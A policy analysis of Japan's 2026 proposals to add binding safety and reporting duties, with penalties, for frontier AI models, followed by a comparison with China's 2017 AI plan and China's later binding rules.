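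Three weeks later the working group disclosed that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). This is the most direct evidence that the voluntary approach has failed in places. But the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the refusals were.

### The November 2026 proposals

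By mid-2026 the government was more worried about what advanced models could do. In June it published a draft revision of its basic plan, then six months old, that highlighted the risk of cyberattacks using AI. It had models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The Act's review clause requires the government to take further measures if changing circumstances make them necessary, and the working group began its review under that clause.

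The group has seven members and sits under the expert panel that advises the AI headquarters. At its second meeting, on 11 November, the secretariat separated AI above a performance threshold from AI below it, and certain specified risks from all others. Only the specified risks of AI above the threshold would need new binding rules. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

A week later the group narrowed the specified risks to misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and to unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. Its outline would put five matters into law:

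- a duty on providers to take measures that keep their AI safe;
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer when the state asks for a report;
- powers for the state to recommend safety measures and then to order them;
- penalties for breaking the reporting duties or disobeying an order;
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates models.

The group called the penalties "indirect", meaning that a provider would face one only after failing to answer the state's requests, not simply for having poor safeguards. The outline is not quite consistent about when penalties would apply, since one passage ties them to ignoring a recommendation and another to disobeying an order. Foreign services would fall under the law if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Companies that build another firm's model into their products would probably have lighter duties, because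 the group thought the original provider was better placed to make the model safe.

The threshold is still undecided. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and some American states, including California, use 10²⁶. A member of the working group objected that the amount of computing needed will fall, so the threshold should also depend on what a model can do. That seems right for a rule about dangerous abilities, though a company can count its computing in advance more easily than it can predict a test result. Other members warned that firms unsure whether the law covered them would hold back.

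The group heard six AI companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules, with government oversight, for frontier developers. It asked that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal reporting duty. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to cover providers and servers abroad, since otherwise the burden would fall on domestic firms. The outline partly addressed all three companies' concerns, with commitments to protect trade secrets, match foreign rules and avoid duplicate paperwork.

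On 27 November the government's panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, and the government wants to complete the bill soon and send it to the Diet, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Kyodo's report of the outline, carried by Sina (2026), likewise describes compulsory safety measures, reports of serious accidents and penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the penalties at up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. Such a fine would be small for the largest developers, which the EU can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

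### An example: a cyberattack with a foreign model

Suppose criminals use an American company's model to break into Japanese hospitals' computers. The police can pursue the criminals under existing law in any case, but the state's options for dealing with the developer depend on which rules apply.

When an AI system behaves abnormally, MIC and METI can point to the advice in their AI Guidelines for Business on monitoring and stopping such behaviour, and they can ask the developer what went wrong. If the developer does not reply, the guidelines provide no further step.

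Article 16 of the present Act allows the government to open an inquiry because the attack has harmed people in Japan. The government can ask for records, advise the developer to block certain requests, and warn other hospitals. If Article 7 covers the developer, the developer has a duty to cooperate, but the state cannot penalise a refusal. If the government had learned of the danger before the attack, even its authority to inquire would have been less certain.

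If the model is above the threshold, the proposals would already have required the developer to take measures against this kind of misuse. The developer would have to report the serious harm, and the government could demand more information, recommend a fix and finally order one, with a penalty for ignoring the order. The order would matter most if the developer had an office or customers in Japan to lose. Japan might have trouble collecting a fine from a firm with neither, a problem that members of the working group raised themselves. They also had no settled answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when the developer is unknown.

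### Reversal or extension?

The working group presented its plan as an extension of existing policy. It wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change. Much of the plan fits that description. It covers few companies, leaves sector regulators in place and penalizes defiance rather than bad results. Its main duty also resembles what METI had long recommended, in that the law sets safety as the goal and lets the provider choose the means. METI never claimed that agile governance could do without law. Oberlaender's 2026 conference paper on four METI reports, *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, found that the reports left a tension between adaptability and legal certainty unresolved. A safety duty without a fixed threshold would create the same tension in binding law.

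However, the plan breaks with earlier policy on two points. Companies above the threshold could no longer decline to take part, whereas voluntary participation had been the defining feature of every Japanese text on AI in general since 2016. The group also justified the new rules by citing "unknown risks" and harm on an unprecedented scale that existing law cannot handle, while Habuka had defended the sector-by-sector approach on the grounds that AI mostly amplifies familiar risks. The plan therefore keeps Habuka's first pillar, makes an exception to the second and gives the third a legal backstop. On balance, it extends the Japanese approach for most AI but reverses it for the most capable models.

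Several of the people now revisiting Japan's AI rules also shaped its earlier policy. Sanae Takaichi, who took the eight principles to the G7 ministers in 2016, is now prime minister, and told an international meeting on 9 November that Japan would review the Act and related systems. George Shishido, the law professor who chairs the working group, sat on MIC's 2016 panel on AI networking. Susumu Hirano, who led the drafting of the 2017 guidelines, chairs the panel now revising the AI Guidelines for Business. Three other members of the working group, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, wrote the ruling party's draft on frontier models in February 2024. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists all three as members of the bodies that prepared the Act, which has no penalties. Some of these experts had therefore already explored binding rules for frontier models, and events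 in 2026 gave the government a reason to return to the idea.

The proposals address only part of the case against voluntary rules. They deal with companies that ignore the state during a dangerous incident, but Wright's main complaint was about discrimination and inequality, which the working group would leave to existing laws and guidelines.

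## How Japan's approach compares with China's 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017, less than four months after Japan's council issued its 2017 strategy. The State Council wanted China to lead the world in AI, but it also set deadlines for ethical norms, laws and safety assessment, subjects the Japanese council left largely to other bodies. The two texts therefore only partly support the common contrast between Chinese plans for dominance and Japanese plans for human-centred AI.

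### Targets and deadlines in China's plan

*A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's State Council, opens by calling AI a new focus of international competition and tying it to national security. It ranks China second in the world for research papers and patents, but says the country lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It sets targets for three dates, with separate figures for the core AI industry and for the related industries AI would stimulate.

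| By | Position of Chinese AI | Core industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's most advanced | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety |
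| 2030 | World's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

In a later chapter, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system that traces what AI does and holds someone accountable. It wanted safety rules first for self-driving vehicles and service robots, which were closest to use, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. Supervision would cover design and use. The State Council also promised tougher discipline for misuse of data, invasions of privacy and unethical conduct.

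These rules were meant to promote AI as well as restrain companies. The chapter's first heading refers to laws and norms that "promote the development of AI", and the State Council wanted early safety rules partly so that new technology could spread quickly. Elsewhere in the plan, it proposed that the state use AI for biometric identification, to analyse video for the police, and to detect changes in public mood early enough to keep society stable. The chapter on rules sets no specific limits on these uses.

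### The two documents side by side

| | Japan's 2017 strategy | China's 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body and authority | A council of agency heads, university presidents and industrialists, created on the prime minister's instruction to coordinate three ministries | The State Council, which instructed all provincial governments and ministries to carry the plan out |
| Targets | Three phases, the last starting between 2025 and 2030; no accidents from human error by 2030 | World leadership by 2030, with industry sizes for 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
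| Money | No overall budget; companies to triple their investment in universities and national research agencies by 2025 | No overall budget; existing public funds, tax incentives and private capital |
| Priority fields | Productivity, health and mobility, with information security across all three | A much longer list, including manufacturing, farming, finance, education, health care, courts, cities and public security |
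| Military use | Not among the priority fields or research goals | A separate section on exchange between civilian and military research, with uses in command, simulation and equipment |
| Law, ethics and safety | Mostly left to other government forums, without deadlines | Deadlines in 2020, 2025 and 2030, with a chapter on laws, standards and supervision |

The most important difference was probably authority. China's State Council issued its plan as notice number 35 of 2017 and, in the covering letter, told every recipient to implement it conscientiously. The Beijing office of NEDO, one of the five agencies under the Japanese council, produced a provisional Japanese translation, *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017). The Japanese council had no comparable power, as its members could follow up on the strategy but could not order a prefecture to do anything. Three ministries jointly ran its secretariat, according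 to the secretariat's progress report.

The two plans were more similar on funding than their reputations suggest. Neither government stated a total budget for its programme, and both expected companies to provide much of the investment. China's State Council described the market as dominant in allocating resources, with public funds as a guide.

### Dominance and human-centred AI

China and Japan both had ambitions to lead, though they are often contrasted as if only China did. China's State Council wrote openly about first-mover advantage and about occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology. The Japanese council presented its roadmap as a way for Japan to lead the world, and wanted to make the country the world's most advanced in medical and care technology.

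Whether Japan's approach looks "human-centric" depends on which document one reads. The phrase comes from the Social Principles of 2019. In the 2017 strategy, the council described AI as a complement to human abilities and then turned to industry. China's State Council also used a similar phrase, "people-centric development". Because China's 2017 plan is an industrial plan and the Social Principles are ethical principles, a fairer comparison is between the Social Principles and the AI governance principles that China's science ministry released three months after them, in June 2019. *Policies and Trends in Artificial Intelligence Development in China, Japan, and Korea* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2023), which is based mainly on documents and on interviews from 2018, mentions these Chinese principles.

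The clearest difference in 2017 was in planning. China had a single document with dates for both industry and rules, while Japan had an industrial strategy and was discussing rules separately in several places. In the Chinese plan, only the military section and the proposals for public surveillance support the view that China's government was less concerned with the individual.

### Binding rules in China

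China's regulators went on to write rules for one technology at a time. The dates on a reference card by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) run as follows:

- **March 2022:** recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online.
- **January 2023:** deep synthesis, the use of AI to create or alter content such as images, sound and video.
- **August 2023:** generative AI services.
- **September 2025:** labels on AI-generated content.
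- **April 2026:** ethics review, on a trial basis.

*Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from the legal guide Legal 500, calls the first of these China's first dedicated regulation of recommendation algorithms. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents of eight jurisdictions and found that the deep synthesis and generative AI rules give providers duties on training data, security assessment, user protection and content control. The labelling rules require providers to mark certain synthetic content both visibly and in a hidden form.

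An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It includes a general clause in which the state undertakes to improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk assessment and safety oversight, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The amendment also raised fines. For serious offences, the authorities can suspend or close a business or revoke its licence, according to China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law highlighting safe AI development*. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions came into force in July 2026.

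China thus had binding rules in place by the 2025 deadline, though it is hard to show that the plan caused them. Regulators may have been responding more to new products than to a timetable from 2017. They also departed from the plan's order, which put ethical norms first. The lawyer Zhao observed in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations dealt mainly with content safety, algorithms and data, and gave only limited guidance on ethics, AI agents or human-like services. The rules therefore focused from the beginning on controlling what people see and publish, and a company that obeys them does not necessarily protect its users.

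Over the same years Japan kept to voluntary rules. In late 2026 its general AI law still had no penalties, though the government was working on them. China had penalties but no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

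China's experience is also relevant to METI's main argument for voluntary rules, that law is too slow for AI. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*, regulators opened a consultation on the human-like services on 27 December 2025, adopted the rules on 10 April 2026 and brought them into force on 15 July, less than seven months after the consultation opened. Binding rules can evidently be made quickly when an executive agency writes them without a parliamentary vote. However, the public consultation lasted only about a month, and a Japanese ministry would need statutory authority to do the same.

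### Explanations for the difference

One explanation is central authority in China, backed by local governments. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada found that fifteen of the country's 34 local governments had published their own AI strategies by October 2018. Together they projected an AI industry worth 429 billion yuan by 2020, nearly three times the national target. This is good evidence that local officials responded to the plan, but it does not measure what they spent, and officials who want to please the central government have a reason to promise too much.

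A second explanation is that Japan's ministries are hard to coordinate, which members of the Japanese council complained about in 2018. But the number of ministries is unlikely to be the obstacle by itself, since seven Chinese agencies issued the generative AI measures and ten issued the ethics review measures. Having someone above the ministries who can settle priorities seems to matter more, which makes this explanation largely the same as the first.

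Market size, capital and talent may explain the differences between the two countries' industries better than the differences between their rules. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, by the foundation's figures. In Japan, Nakamura (2019) cited press reports that the education ministry needed 10 billion yen for joint development with more than twenty companies, a cost that might reach 100 billion over ten years. Nakamura doubted that this could compete with Google and Apple, which he said invested as much every year. He also recalled an earlier state computing project that had failed after ten years and 50 billion yen.

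Talent is harder to compare. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, predicted a shortage of up to five million qualified workers in China, about a hundred times the shortage forecast for Japan, but the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Private investment is also an unreliable basis for comparison. In 2024 it came to $9.3 billion for AI in China and $109.1 billion in the United States, yet by mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones, according to figures collected by Prabhakar and colleagues. State funding, which the investment figures exclude, may partly explain why the gap between the models was so small.

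The last explanation is that Japan wanted rules compatible with those of its G7 partners. This fits the Social Principles, which the panel wrote partly for the G7 and the OECD. China's State Council instead favoured new international AI organisations in 2017, and on 6 November 2026 Chinese lawmakers ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). But compatibility with the G7 cannot fully explain why Japan avoided binding rules at home, because France, Germany and Italy are also members and apply the EU's AI Act. South Korea, which is outside the G7 but also has close ties to the United States, brought a comprehensive AI law into force in January 2026.

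The comparative studies best support central authority as an explanation, with capital as a second factor in industrial growth. The foundation documented both, but its research predates all the binding Chinese rules listed above, so it cannot explain them. The most useful finding on those rules is from Prabhakar and colleagues, who observed that China can add targeted rules quickly and attach them to existing cybersecurity and data institutions. Neither study tested one cause against another, and neither offers much evidence on the G7 explanation.

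### What industrial results cannot show

China's stronger AI industry does not show that binding rules work better, or even that they do no harm. Chinese start-ups were already attracting nearly half of the world's funding five years before China introduced its rules on algorithms, and the United States has the strongest models without a comprehensive federal AI law. Japan's smaller industry does not show that voluntary rules failed either, because capital, computing power and skilled people affect an industry whatever its rules are.

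Judging the rules themselves would require evidence of how often AI harmed people, whether companies changed their behaviour and whether victims obtained redress. Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement and outcomes and assessed only what each government had put in writing. They also noted that information about enforcement in China is more public in some sectors than in others. The refusals to cooperate that Japan's working group disclosed in 2026 provide a little of the evidence needed, but there is no comparable figure for China.

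The two governments' policies now look more alike in some respects than they did in 2017. At a meeting on 16 October 2026, China's State Council called for wider use of AI in industry, stronger risk assessment and different measures for different industries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). Japanese officials have long defended regulation by sector in similar terms.

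### Japan's aim in late 2026

Japan has also become more explicit about its rank, and will declare its aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (25 November 2026). This is more modest than the council's talk of leading the world. The government plans to include this aim in three national security documents that it will revise by the end of the year, and the ruling party has broadly approved an outline of the sections on economic security.

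The outline calls for less dependence on other countries' AI, on the grounds that diplomacy and defence will rest on economic and technological strength. Japan's council did not connect AI with defence in its 2017 goals, whereas China's State Council did throughout its plan. The proposed investments concentrate on automated driving, which was already in the Japanese council's roadmap, and on physical AI, where the government hopes to gain an advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries.
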